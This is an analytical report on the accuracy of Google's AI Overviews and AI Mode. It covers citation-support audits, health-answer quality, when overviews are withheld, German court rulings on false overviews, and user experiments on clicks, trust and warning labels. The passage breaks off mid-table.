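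The 57% and 11% figures differ mostly because they use different units. Oumi failed an overview if any claim lacked support, while Xu and colleagues counted individual claims. Their overviews contained about 13 claims each, so even a low error rate per claim will leave a bad claim in many of them. At least one claim was inconsistent in 58% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked, which is close to Oumi's 57%.

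The results still differ when all the studies count smaller units, such as claims. Oumi found 33% of claims unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues found 53% of cited statements unsupported, or 43% after a correction. Several methodological choices help explain why these figures are so much higher than 11%.

One difference between the studies is how much text the grader could use. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that the links pointed to, and Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages cited for that claim. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any page the overview cited. A claim supported only by the paragraph after the linked passage, or by a page linked elsewhere in the overview, could therefore pass their test and fail at least one of the others.

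The teams also disagreed about what needs support. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues counted this as unsupported. Xu and colleagues had set their software to skip advice and recommendations, so it would not have checked the sentence. Advice is a large part of what people want from a health answer, so leaving it out is a serious gap in the 11% figure.

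The type of question probably matters too. In the trending searches, health was the best-supported category, with 94.8% of claims consistent, though it included only 74 overviews. The HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often described one person's situation in detail. A page that covers a health story in the news is easier to find than one that covers a particular patient. Consistent with this, support in Agnoli and colleagues' sample fell modestly as the number of physicians' criteria increased.

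The studies also differed in how they handled pages that the software couldn't read. Xu and colleagues skipped social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the links. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site was in fact supported there, their 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also inflated the figure, for the reason given above. Agnoli and colleagues excluded statements that they couldn't settle because a page was missing, about 11% of the total. Oumi kept only overviews for which it could find every cited passage, so it assessed 1,609 of 4,326 searches. Nobody knows whether the overviews it discarded were better or worse than those it kept.

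The automated graders differ in strictness. Two people checked 100 verdicts from Xu and colleagues' software and agreed with 98. The software was worse at finding claims, missing about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews. Agnoli and colleagues' grader agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the person found support and the software did not.

Agnoli and colleagues used that check to correct their result. Of the statements that people judged supported, the software had recognised 76.1%, which is its sensitivity. Of those that people judged unsupported, it had recognised 90.9%, its specificity. The standard correction is

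corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For an observed rate of 47.1%, the corrected rate is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction depends on only 100 hand-checked statements.

Oumi graded its own audit with HallOumi++, an unreleased successor to the model that Agnoli and colleagues used. If the newer model is as strict as the old one, Oumi's support figures are too low as well. Webb reports a false negative rate of only about 3%, but that rate comes from 25 accurate overviews, too few to rule this out.

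For ordinary searches, the best estimate is that between one in twenty and one in nine claims lack support in the linked pages. For detailed health questions, roughly four in ten cited statements lack support. The health overviews also contained factual statements with no citation, which made up 20.8% of their text units and are not counted in the support rate.

### Missing caveats and conflicting advice

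In the HealthBench audit, overviews did worst on completeness, earning 21.6% of the available points. Physicians had assigned these points to key steps, caveats and symptoms for which someone should see a doctor.

The test itself explains some of this. Physicians wrote the criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than overviews, and longer overviews scored somewhat better. A summary that met a dozen criteria might be too long to read at the top of a results page. But an overview should cut everything else before it cuts the red flags. The results are better here. On 413 questions about possible emergencies, 94.9% of overviews told people to seek care with suitable urgency, and about 21 overviews did not.

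Hu and colleagues coded whether each answer suggested consulting a health professional, and found this safeguard in 11% of overviews and 7% of featured snippets. Some questions don't need one, such as when babies start to smile, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed list of questions that do. In their set of yes-or-no questions, explicit safeguards appeared in 13% to 21% of overviews, depending on the wording. That still seems low, since many of these questions asked whether something is safe in pregnancy.

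The coders also compared overviews with snippets on the 322 results pages where Google showed both, and the two conflicted in 32.3% of cases. When the coders compared only the highlighted text, which is what a hurried reader would see, the figure rose to 40.7%.

A conflict between an overview and a snippet does not necessarily mean that either is wrong, since two sources can reasonably give different ranges for how long baby acne lasts. The two can also agree and both be wrong. Most of the conflicts were mismatched numbers, which appeared on about 60 pages. About six pages had direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe". Agreement between coders on this measure was acceptable but not excellent, and the searches date from April 2025, before the upgrade to Gemini 3.

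Still, a conflict is a warning sign that Google could detect, because it supplies both texts. It could also detect conflicts between an overview and the ordinary search results. In late 2025, a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google responded that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, in an overview directly above a Daily Mail headline about it.

### Are citations a sign that a health answer is right?

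Google argues that overviews can be trusted because search results back them up. If so, the share of an answer's statements that its links support should roughly indicate whether the answer is good, and a system could use that share to decide when to stay silent.

Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between an overview's support rate and its score for accuracy and completeness on their health questions. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on average, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. Scores were also only weakly related to the credibility of the sources, rising slightly with ratings on one website credibility checklist and falling slightly with ratings on another.

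They offer three possible explanations. The pages may be out of date or out of line with medical consensus, so matching them doesn't make an overview accurate. Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training. Or the system may write the answer first and look for matching links afterwards. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require comparing overviews with the same model's answers without access to search.

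Two other factors could bring the correlation close to zero, even if supported sentences were much more likely to be true than unsupported ones. First, most of the lost points were for missing content, and a support check covers only the statements an overview contains. An overview with three well-supported sentences could still score badly if it omitted the five things a physician wanted. Second, the support rates are noisy because they come from an imperfect grader and only a few statements per overview.

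Oumi's data suggest that accuracy and support may be related, at least for simple facts. About two-thirds of claims were supported in overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with only about half in those that answered incorrectly. Agnoli and colleagues also found a faint relationship, with a correlation of 0.06, when they looked only at shorter questions.

So the presence of citations shouldn't raise confidence in a health answer, and even citations that support its claims should raise it only a little. If a cited source doesn't support a claim, that is still a good reason to withhold the claim, since a reader who follows the link won't be able to confirm it. Passing a support check is a much weaker reason to show the answer, because the check doesn't detect omissions such as the missing listeria warning.

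## When do companies withhold an answer, and what pushes them to?

Google says in its 2025 document that it tries to show overviews only where they add something and where it has "high confidence" in the response, and to keep them off sensitive topics. Xu and colleagues quote a version of the policy that also covers "rapidly evolving" topics. Google doesn't publish its thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led it to withhold a particular overview.

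The rule is looser for AI Mode, which people open on purpose. Google says AI Mode will answer "far more queries" than overviews do, and attributes this to its more advanced models. Demand evidently mattered too, since the same document says Google introduced AI Mode after "power users" asked for AI responses to more of their searches. The gap may therefore persist even as overviews get better models. AI Mode still holds back in some cases. If a search suggests that someone may be thinking of self-harm, for instance, it is meant to show links and existing search features.

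### Learning from what people ignore

Google also withholds overviews on the kinds of searches where people don't use them. Robby Stein, a vice president of product at Google Search, described this in a CNN interview covered by Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Overviews Show Less When Users Don't Engage*. He gave the example of searches for an athlete's name, where people usually want photos, biographical details and social media links. Google tried overviews on these searches, found that hardly anyone clicked on them or valued them, and stopped showing them.

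Engagement is a sensible way to test whether people want an overview, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people look up the normal range for a liver test, and the overview gives a range that is wrong for 300 of them because of their age or sex. Those 300 see the same clear range as everyone else and have no more reason to scroll past it, so the system records overviews on liver tests as popular.

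Errors can even raise engagement. A false claim that a company is running a scam gives people a strong reason to press "Show more". Correct answers can look ignored, because someone who finds the storage time for rice in the first line may close the page without clicking anything. Stein said Google looks at "lots of metrics", which may correct for some of this, but did not say how.

Engagement data is also scarcest for unusual searches, such as the one about eating rocks, and some of the worst overviews have appeared on these searches. Taken literally, Stein's statement that Google will "only show them if users have engaged" would rule out an overview for any new search. Presumably the system learns from similar searches instead, so a question about how many rocks to eat could still get an overview because it resembles other questions about diet.

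Researchers found that Google's AI Overviews fell by 52% in mid-2024, to 8% of queries. Search Engine Journal suggests that low user engagement may explain the drop. Google's embarrassment over bad answers fits the timing at least as well and may have been the larger cause, since the company had just tightened the triggers for overviews after answers about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza spread.

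### Which searches get an overview

Xu and colleagues' trending searches provide the best outside evidence on the trigger. The overall rate was 13.7%, but rates varied thirteenfold between topics.

| Topic | Searches with an overview | Claims consistent with the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% | 91.4% |
| Science | 39.9% | 91.8% |
| Health | 26.6% | 94.8% |
| Business and finance | 26.2% | 91.4% |
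| Jobs and education | 17.1% | 76.9% |
| Politics | 7.5% | 93.7% |
| Climate, mostly weather | 7.4% | 48.2% |

The low rate of overviews for politics and the 9.6% rate for law and government fit Google's policy on sensitive topics. The rate for health searches, about twice the average, doesn't fit, because a wrong answer about a drug can do more damage than one about a senator's age.

A low rate can have causes other than caution, however. Overviews appeared on only 9.8% of sports searches and 3.5% of beauty and fashion searches, and neither topic is especially sensitive. Many of those searches were probably just names, as in Stein's example. Two-word searches made up about 41% of the whole sample, and only 3.4% of them brought up an overview.

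The wording of a search matters more than its topic. Among searches phrased as questions, where the overall rate was 64.7%, it depended on the first word:

- "how": 84.3%
- "why": 73.4%
- "who": 47.9%
- "did": 39.8%

The order makes more sense if Google mainly considers what an overview would add. A fact box can already name the director of a film, but it can't explain why the film flopped. If confidence were the main influence, the order would probably be reversed, because a "who" question usually has a short answer that a system can check, while the answer to a "why" question may run to several paragraphs. Xu and colleagues note that open-ended questions are also where unsupported claims could do the most harm.

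Across the 19 topics, they found no significant link between how often overviews appeared and how well the cited pages supported them (r = 0.31, p = 0.19). They conclude that a topic with few overviews isn't necessarily safer. That is fair, but with only 19 topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. On the other hand, weather probably inflates the correlation they did find, because it has few overviews and its support score is artificially low due to changing forecasts.

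A deeper problem with interpreting this result is that the researchers could grade only the overviews Google showed. Suppose Google drafts an overview for every search and shows only the drafts that pass a fixed confidence threshold. Difficult topics would then get fewer overviews, but these would be roughly as good as the ones on easy topics, so the correlation would be close to zero. It would also be close to zero if Google ignored confidence and its drafts were equally good on every topic. Excluding searches for real-time information, support was between 85.9% and 94.8% for 18 of the 19 topics, which is consistent with both explanations. Only Google could settle the question, by releasing the drafts it withheld, if it keeps any.

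The evidence on fast-changing topics is mixed. The low rate for weather fits the "rapidly evolving" limit. But on 2 April, when NASA launched the Artemis II mission, overviews appeared on 32.1% of trending searches, more than double the usual rate. The rate also rose to 22.3% on 16 March, the day of the Oscars coverage and the selection for the US college basketball tournament. Many of those searches may have been about settled facts, such as the names of the crew. Still, Google doesn't seem to withhold overviews whenever a subject is in the news. Xu and colleagues consider this tolerable for sport and entertainment but more worrying for an election or a public-health emergency.

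### Why the rates differ so much between samples

In September 2026, Google showed overviews for all but 129 of the 3,610 health questions for which Agnoli and colleagues captured results. That rate, 96.4%, is about seven times the rate in the trending sample.

Most of the gap comes from differences in the kind of search. Just over half of the trending searches were about sport. The typical trending search was two or three words long, while the median health question had 31 words. Longer searches bring up overviews more often, even when they aren't questions. Among trending searches not phrased as questions, overviews appeared for 9.9% of single-word searches and 38.7% of those with six words or more.

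Length and phrasing don't explain the whole difference. Going by Xu and colleagues' counts, trending questions of six words or more brought up an overview about two-thirds of the time, well below the 96.4% for health questions. The health questions were even longer, and they asked for explanation and advice, whereas a trending question might ask when a game starts. Google had also redesigned Search between the two studies, so it may have been showing more overviews by September.

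Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an ordinary person sees an overview. A sample of trending searches leaves out most routine ones, such as looking for a bank's login page, and few people type 31 words into a search box. Xu and colleagues' rate also rose slightly, from 13.7% to 16.0%, when they counted each trending search only once.

The 96.4% figure does show that Google doesn't treat health as a topic to avoid, even when the question is long, personal and potentially urgent.

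### Risky questions and missing sources

Google says that web results support what overviews show, so the system should show no overview when it can't find a page to cite. It seemed to follow that rule in the trending sample, where all 7,583 overviews had at least one citation.

It didn't follow it on the health questions. Agnoli and colleagues found 327 overviews with no citations, about 9% of the total. They sorted the questions by how much harm a poor answer could do. The high-risk category covered possible emergencies and questions where an incomplete answer could omit something the person needed to decide.

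| Risk of the question | Overviews with no citation |
|---|---|
| Low | 6.4% |
| Medium | 8.1% |
| High | 17.6% |

A cautious system would do the reverse. Based on the shares, roughly 120 high-risk questions got an answer with nothing for the reader to check.

But the cause may be the complexity of the questions rather than their risk. Questions that got an uncited overview averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the rest, and a long account of one person's symptoms is hard to match to any web page. Uncited answers were also more common when physicians had listed more criteria for a good reply. Perhaps the system can't find pages that fit a complicated case and answers from the model's training instead. That would explain the pattern even if Google never decided to be less careful about emergencies.

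The explanation doesn't excuse the result, because failing to find a supporting page is one of the few warning signs a system can easily detect, and here the system apparently wrote the answer anyway. The uncited overviews scored about as well as the others against the physicians' criteria, but readers couldn't know that.

Complete silence may be the wrong response to a possible emergency. A system should tell someone who describes crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, even if it has no good source to cite. Google can prepare and check that instruction in advance, so the system could show it as a partial answer and leave the rest to the links.

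### Silence by topic or by confidence

A company can withhold answers by topic, by confidence or by both. The two rules fail in different ways.

A topic rule works even when the system is confidently wrong, which is the best argument for having one. For example, a rule against describing little-known people would have stopped the overview that named an alleged fraudster as a professional footballer. Topic rules also take little computation, since the system can apply them before it writes anything. A company could publish its list of excluded topics so that readers knew what a missing overview meant.

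But blocking answers by topic is crude. A rule against overviews on politics blocks "when do polls close in Ohio" along with questions about whether a candidate took bribes. When political overviews did appear, their claims were among the best supported in the trending sample. These may have been easy cases that a filter let through, but they show that Google can answer some political questions well. Topic rules also work only if the system recognises the topic. After Google removed its overviews for two liver-test searches, reporters got one back by typing an abbreviation.

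Companies also avoid some topics so they don't appear to take sides. Google says it designed AI Mode to avoid responses that people could interpret as taking a position on a disputed topic. Even an accurate answer about abortion law can bring complaints of bias. Silence on politics may therefore protect the company more than the reader, and it doesn't necessarily mean the system was unsure.

A confidence rule can separate the polling hours from the bribery question. It can also catch a bad answer on a harmless topic that nobody thought to put on a list, such as cookery. But it relies on the system's estimate of its own accuracy, which can be badly wrong. Confidence also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer would do. A 5% chance of error that is fine for the running time of a film would be alarming for a dose of warfarin.

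Companies should set the confidence a system needs according to the topic, and ban answers outright only on subjects where its confidence is known to be unreliable. Google's policy on "Your Money or Your Life" searches partly does this by setting a higher standard for the sources an overview draws on, which may be why health had the best support in the trending sample. Google doesn't say that it also sets a higher standard for showing an overview at all, and the HealthBench results suggest that any such standard is low.

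Outsiders could better judge when and why companies withhold answers if they had more information. Xu and colleagues recommend that Google publish clearer rules on when overviews appear, set measurable performance targets for each category and support independent audits. Publishing an exact threshold might help spammers evade it, but that risk doesn't justify keeping the list of restricted topics or the error rates private.

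### The Munich ruling

Bad publicity has pushed companies to withhold answers case by case. Courts can impose a more lasting obligation, and the most important ruling so far comes from the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026). The judgment is dated 28 May 2026, but it reached the international press only in mid-June, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) gives the date of the ruling as 12 June.

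Two related Munich publishers brought the case. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", a term that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices, including subscription traps, invoices for phone calls that never happened and frequent name changes. It then advised readers what to do.

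The overview had mixed the publishers up with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning didn't mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies.

The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the hearing, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious firm.

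The Munich court granted most of the publishers' requests, issuing an interim injunction against the false statements with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. Under earlier rulings by Germany's highest civil court, a search engine has to act against a result only after someone points out an obvious violation of the law. The Munich court declined to extend that protection to overviews, for three main reasons.

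First, it held that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google's AI had written it in its own words and structure and had added claims that none of the sources made. Only Google controls the AI and its algorithms, so Google is responsible for what they produce.

Second, Google can compare an overview with the pages it summarizes, whereas a search engine can't investigate every website it links to. The court noted that Google hadn't made that comparison even after the publishers complained.

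Third, the court reasoned that overviews may be convenient but aren't necessary, because links already help people find their way around the internet. The earlier case law protected search engines because nobody could do that without them.

### Links, warnings and the right to be wrong

At the hearing, Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The Munich court disagreed and applied to overviews a principle that German courts already use for newspapers. A newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The court added that if people had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claims for it.

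The court also observed that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. That seems to leave some room for a better warning, but probably not much, because the injunction also covers the second disputed overview, which said only that there were "indications" of scams. An accurate warning would have had to say that no source connected the publishers with the other companies, and then there would have been no reason to show the claim.

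More relevant to confidence thresholds, the court also required Google to provide evidence that several of the claims were true, because they were so damaging. Google pointed to angry customer reviews, but the court replied that reviews by unknown users don't prove the claims in them, and that Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them. So an overview can be grounded in its sources and still be unlawful. For accusations, the court's test was whether they were true, which is harder to meet than the test Google describes in its own policy.

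The court gave little weight to free speech. It reasoned that an opinion written by an AI is the output of an algorithm and not anybody's conviction, so offering one is mainly a business activity.

It is less clear whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains. The Munich court raised the possibility of limiting the duty to cases where the company has been told of a problem, but did not decide the point because the publishers had told Google twice. It did rule out limiting the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. That seems right, because a company that answers complaints quickly could keep its confidence threshold unchanged and still avoid most fines.

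Google announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). It said that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate and that they are designed to reflect what is on the web. Even if most overviews are accurate, that doesn't help a publisher accused of fraud in an inaccurate one. The accusation also wasn't on any of the linked pages, so the overview wasn't reflecting what they said.

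### Other German decisions

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin Regional Court II (LG Berlin II, 2026) rejected a perfume company's claim against both AI Overviews and AI Mode. The company had objected to answers that listed cheap imitations of its scents by brand name. The court held that Google wasn't using the trademarks itself. In its view, Google doesn't steer the answers' content or present them as its own advertising, and only provides the technical means for showing what other websites say.

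The Munich and Berlin rulings could both be correct, because the courts were answering different legal questions. Grünecker presents the rulings as competing views of what a search engine is, and finds Berlin's closer to how AI search works. The Munich court does describe Google as controlling what the AI produces, while the Berlin court says it doesn't. But a trademark claim depends on whether a company used a brand name in its own commercial communication, and an accurate answer can still infringe. The perfume company didn't complain of false accusations, and it told the court that it wasn't relying on any failure by Google to act after a warning.

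In an earlier case, closer to the health errors, plastic surgeons asked the Frankfurt Regional Court in September 2025 to stop an overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that the court refused because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false". The judges accepted that overviews can affect competition by drawing clicks away from websites, and left open the possibility that a company could be liable for an overview that was objectively wrong.

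The latest decision, an order that the Aachen Regional Court made on 24 September 2026, concerns a requested answer (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). A doctor who had recently left a university hospital learned from a colleague what Google's AI Mode produced for his name and the German word for being suspended from work. It reported a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. The doctor asked Google to delete the text the same day, but Google refused, and a lawyer's letter didn't get it removed either.

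The Aachen court banned the statements less than four weeks after the doctor first heard of them. It relied expressly on the Munich ruling and emphasised that Google had known about the error and declined to act. It also said that Google's own AI would have identified the statements as false if Google had given it the doctor's objections. Such a check won't always work, since a model can repeat its own mistake, but the criticism is fair because Google didn't try it.

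### Does it matter in court that nobody asked?

None of these courts treated the absence of a request as a reason for liability. The Munich court came closest when it argued that people don't need overviews to use the internet. A post on Oxford Law Blogs treats that argument as decisive, since the old protection for search engines depended on their being indispensable. But an answer can be unnecessary even if someone requested it. AI Mode, for example, is no more essential to finding a website than an overview is.

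The Aachen order confirms that the distinction has made little difference so far. The person searching for the doctor got the false answer in AI Mode, and in Pfitzer's account the court simply applied the Munich reasoning. Pfitzer also mentions a comparable German decision against X over statements by its chatbot, Grok. Giving the distinction little weight makes sense for defamation, because a false accusation damages the person it names whether or not the reader wanted an AI's opinion.

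The distinction matters more for how a company can respond to a ruling. Techdirt points out that Google could comply by removing overviews in Germany, which would be "messy, but doable", while a chatbot has nothing to offer without its AI text. A company can therefore withhold an unrequested answer more easily than a requested one, even if the legal duty is the same.

### What liability rewards

These rulings give companies a reason to stay silent about accusations against identifiable people and businesses. Because overviews vary, Google can't easily guarantee that a banned statement will never return. The Munich court made this point when it refused to treat the matter as closed after the text had changed. The safest way for Google to comply is to stop showing overviews for searches that combine the publishers' name with words like "scam".

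They do much less for the patient who reads the wrong range for a liver test. The Munich and Aachen claims both rested on a person's or company's right to protect their reputation, and a misleading number about liver enzymes damages nobody's reputation. An injured patient would need a different legal claim, and would first have to discover that the overview was wrong. The Frankfurt case suggests that patients could be protected indirectly, because a medical business can object when an overview misdescribes its treatments. But a business will sue over errors that drive away customers, which aren't necessarily the errors that hurt patients.

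Liability could still improve answers on other topics as a side effect. If Google builds a reliable way to check overviews against their sources for complaints about people, it could use the same method for health. The rulings don't require this, and if the check is expensive, Google may well limit it to searches where it could face a fine.

The rulings also create some risk that companies will withhold too many answers. Grünecker warns that broad liability could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Real fraudsters can complain as easily as honest publishers, and Google may find it easier to drop a true warning than to prove it, especially when its evidence is a set of anonymous reviews. Users who never see the warning can't sue over its absence. On a results page, losing the warning does only modest harm because the links to reviews and consumer warnings remain.

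## Do readers check these answers, and do warnings help?

Google told the Munich court that people can follow the links in an overview and that they know not to trust AI blindly. Researchers have tested both claims and found that people rarely follow the links. People do trust text less when they know an AI wrote it, but that doesn't mean they can tell which answers are unreliable.

### Fewer clicks

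The best evidence on clicks comes from a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States to use a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 396 of them, Google looked the same as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

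The main comparison is between the first two groups, on the 41% of searches where Google produced an overview. The figures are from the June 2026 revision, as PPC Land reported them.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

Overviews cut organic clicks (clicks on links that aren't adverts) by 39.8% and raised the share of searches that ended without an organic click by 34.5%. In the first draft, from April, these figures were 38% and 33%.

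On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected. More than 95% of each group said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any change to Google or weren't sure, so few can have been reacting to the experiment itself.

The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. Hiding those raised clicks by 88%, while hiding the ones further down made no measurable difference. But Google chooses the position, so the searches with a lower overview may have been different. The effect was clear only in searches for information. It was too small to detect when people were trying to reach a particular site or buy something, though there were fewer of those searches.

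Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the browsing records of 900 US adults, covering 68,879 Google searches in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the overview on 1% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing an overview (26% against 16%).

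Pew's study was observational, and overviews tend to appear on longer searches and questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The field experiment largely resolves the concern about which searches get overviews, because it randomly assigned who saw them and the drop in clicks was nearly as large. But Pew's click rates are probably too low. Its researchers re-ran the searches in April to identify the links on each page, so they would have missed clicks on any link that had since disappeared.

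In both sources, few people use the links inside an overview. Agarwal and Sen report that these links drew about 8% of clicks in their experiment. In Pew's data, they drew roughly one click in nine on pages with an overview.

### What a missing click says about checking

People click links to find answers as well as to check them, so a drop in clicks doesn't necessarily mean that overviews have stopped people from checking what they read. Someone who sees no overview opens a food-safety page about rice to find the answer, and may not compare it with a second page. If an overview supplies the answer, that visit disappears, but no check is lost. People can also check without clicking, by reading the text beneath the links. And if the overview is right, a check would not have changed anything.

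In the click data, 73% of searches with an overview ended without a visit to an outside site, so at most 27% can have included a check against a page opened from the results. The true share must be lower, because people open pages for other reasons too. People don't seem to have made up for the lack of checking by searching again. In the April draft, those who saw overviews made about 98 searches each over the two weeks and those who didn't made about 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

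Overviews probably replaced some real reading along with quick glances. Google has argued that the clicks that remain are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in how long people spent on a page, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they pressed the back button. If overviews had mostly removed quick glances, the remaining visits should have been longer.

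People whose overviews were removed rated their satisfaction with Google at 4.0 out of 5, the same as people who kept them, and the two groups gave practically identical ratings for quality of information and ease of finding it. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Frommholz (2026) found slight trends in favour of summaries, including on satisfaction, but none was statistically significant among the 30 participants.

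This is good evidence that searchers lose little when a results page has no overview. But the survey asked about two weeks of searching in general, so it could miss a large benefit on a handful of searches. Satisfied searchers also may not be well informed, and Agarwal and Sen did not test what anybody had learned or record whether the overviews were right.

### When the summary is wrong or one-sided

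Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, did test what people had learned. They gave each of 261 people a working search engine and one of three medical questions with a settled answer, such as whether traction helps low back pain (it doesn't). One group saw only links. A second group also saw an AI overview that the researchers had prompted to give the wrong answer.

The false overview reduced the share of people who answered correctly to 43.2%, compared with 65.9% among people who saw only links. Those who saw the overview were still about as confident as the links-only group, at 5.27 against 5.33 on a seven-point scale.

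The overview also made people less likely to open search results. Of those who saw it, 64.2% opened at least one result, compared with 85.2% of the links-only group. Across the whole experiment, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, versus 40% for those who didn't.

This comparison is weaker evidence that checking works than it seems. Bink and colleagues made it only after seeing their main results, and the people who opened results came disproportionately from the group that saw no false overview. The links were also skewed toward "yes". Results whose text said only "yes" were about twice as common as those that said only "no", although the right answer to two of the three questions was no. About a third of the links-only group answered incorrectly, even though they saw no AI overview.

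A third group saw the same false overview alongside a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but refused to answer the question. This was a far more elaborate warning than any company attaches to its summaries, but the results were disappointing. The share of correct answers was 52.2%, between those of the other two groups, and only 42.4% of the group opened a search result. They spent an average of about three minutes talking to the chatbot, and many seem to have had little patience left for the links. One told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

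A summary can also sway people without stating anything false. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral. Most pages also had an AI summary of about 100 words, which drew only on those results but covered just the benefits or just the harms.

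The summaries moved people's attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, in whichever direction the summary leaned. They also affected people's intentions and policy support, though this effect was clear only when the summary was about harms. Evidence for the other side was on the same page. People spent no longer on pages with a summary, even though there was more to read, so they may have skimmed the list beneath it.

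A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but position made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. In the field experiment, by contrast, overviews lower down the page had no effect on clicks. The most likely reason for the difference is that Xu, Dash and colleagues asked people to browse the page, whereas someone using Google may never scroll that far. If so, moving an overview down would mainly protect people who don't scroll to it.

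The experiment is a limited guide to real searches because the links didn't work, so nobody could investigate further, and the summaries were one-sided by design. Still, it is evidence that summaries can sway people by leaving things out, which a check on individual claims would miss.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an estimate that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking. Readers can't check them all, so the most useful thing a page can do is show which answers to doubt.

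### Labels, links and coloured marks

Li and Aral (2025) ran the largest experiment on such signs, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, text from real AI Overviews for nine searches, including how often adults need vaccines and whether more gun control would raise or lower crime. They kept the text for each search the same and varied what surrounded it. People rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and said whether they would share it with a friend.

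| What changed | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| People learned that the text came from an AI, not from ordinary search | Lower |
| The answer had reference links | Higher |
| The links were broken, invalid or made up | Same as for valid links |
| Orange marks on passages where the AI had low confidence | Lower |
| Orange marks, plus green marks where it had high confidence | Lower, but by less |
| A note that few users had found the answer helpful, compared with a note that most had | Lower |
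| Google's own explanation of how overviews work | No change on average |

Willingness to share moved in the same direction as trust in each case.

The first result gives Google some support, since people who know that a machine wrote an answer discount it a little. But this is the least secure finding in the experiment, the only one whose significance changed when Li and Aral re-tested their results with a different statistical method. The discount also depends on people noticing the label, and it was smaller among frequent users of AI, a group that has presumably grown since.

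The result for links is more worrying because people trusted an answer more when it had links, even worthless ones. An overview's links are supposed to let readers catch its mistakes, but a reader who is reassured by a link and doesn't open it becomes more confident without seeing any evidence. Links weren't useless, since people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, similarly reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. The audits suggest that weak support is common.

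Google tells users that its feature uses high-quality web results to reduce errors. This explanation made no difference to most participants, but it similarly raised trust among those who had never used generative AI, who are probably the least able to judge the claim.

The coloured marks are the experiment's closest thing to a true hedge, because they distinguish the doubtful parts of an answer from the rest. Li and Aral conclude that the marks make people less trusting "whether that confidence is high or low". That slightly overstates what they tested. No group saw only the green marks for confident passages, so the orange marks for doubtful ones may have caused the whole drop in trust in the mixed version, and the green marks may even have made it smaller. The experiment does show that marking the confident passages as well doesn't cancel the drop.

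People who saw the marks also clicked less and spent less time on the answers. They seem to have lost interest, although the designer of an orange mark presumably hopes it will prompt readers to investigate.

### Why lower trust isn't better judgement

A hedge helps readers sort right answers from wrong ones only if it lowers their trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. In an invented example, a search engine shows 100 overviews, 90 right and 10 wrong, and readers believe 80% of what they see. The engine could add a general warning that lowers this to 60% for every overview. Or it could hedge only 15 of them, 5 wrong and 10 right, which readers then believe 40% of the time.

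| | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 72 | 8 |
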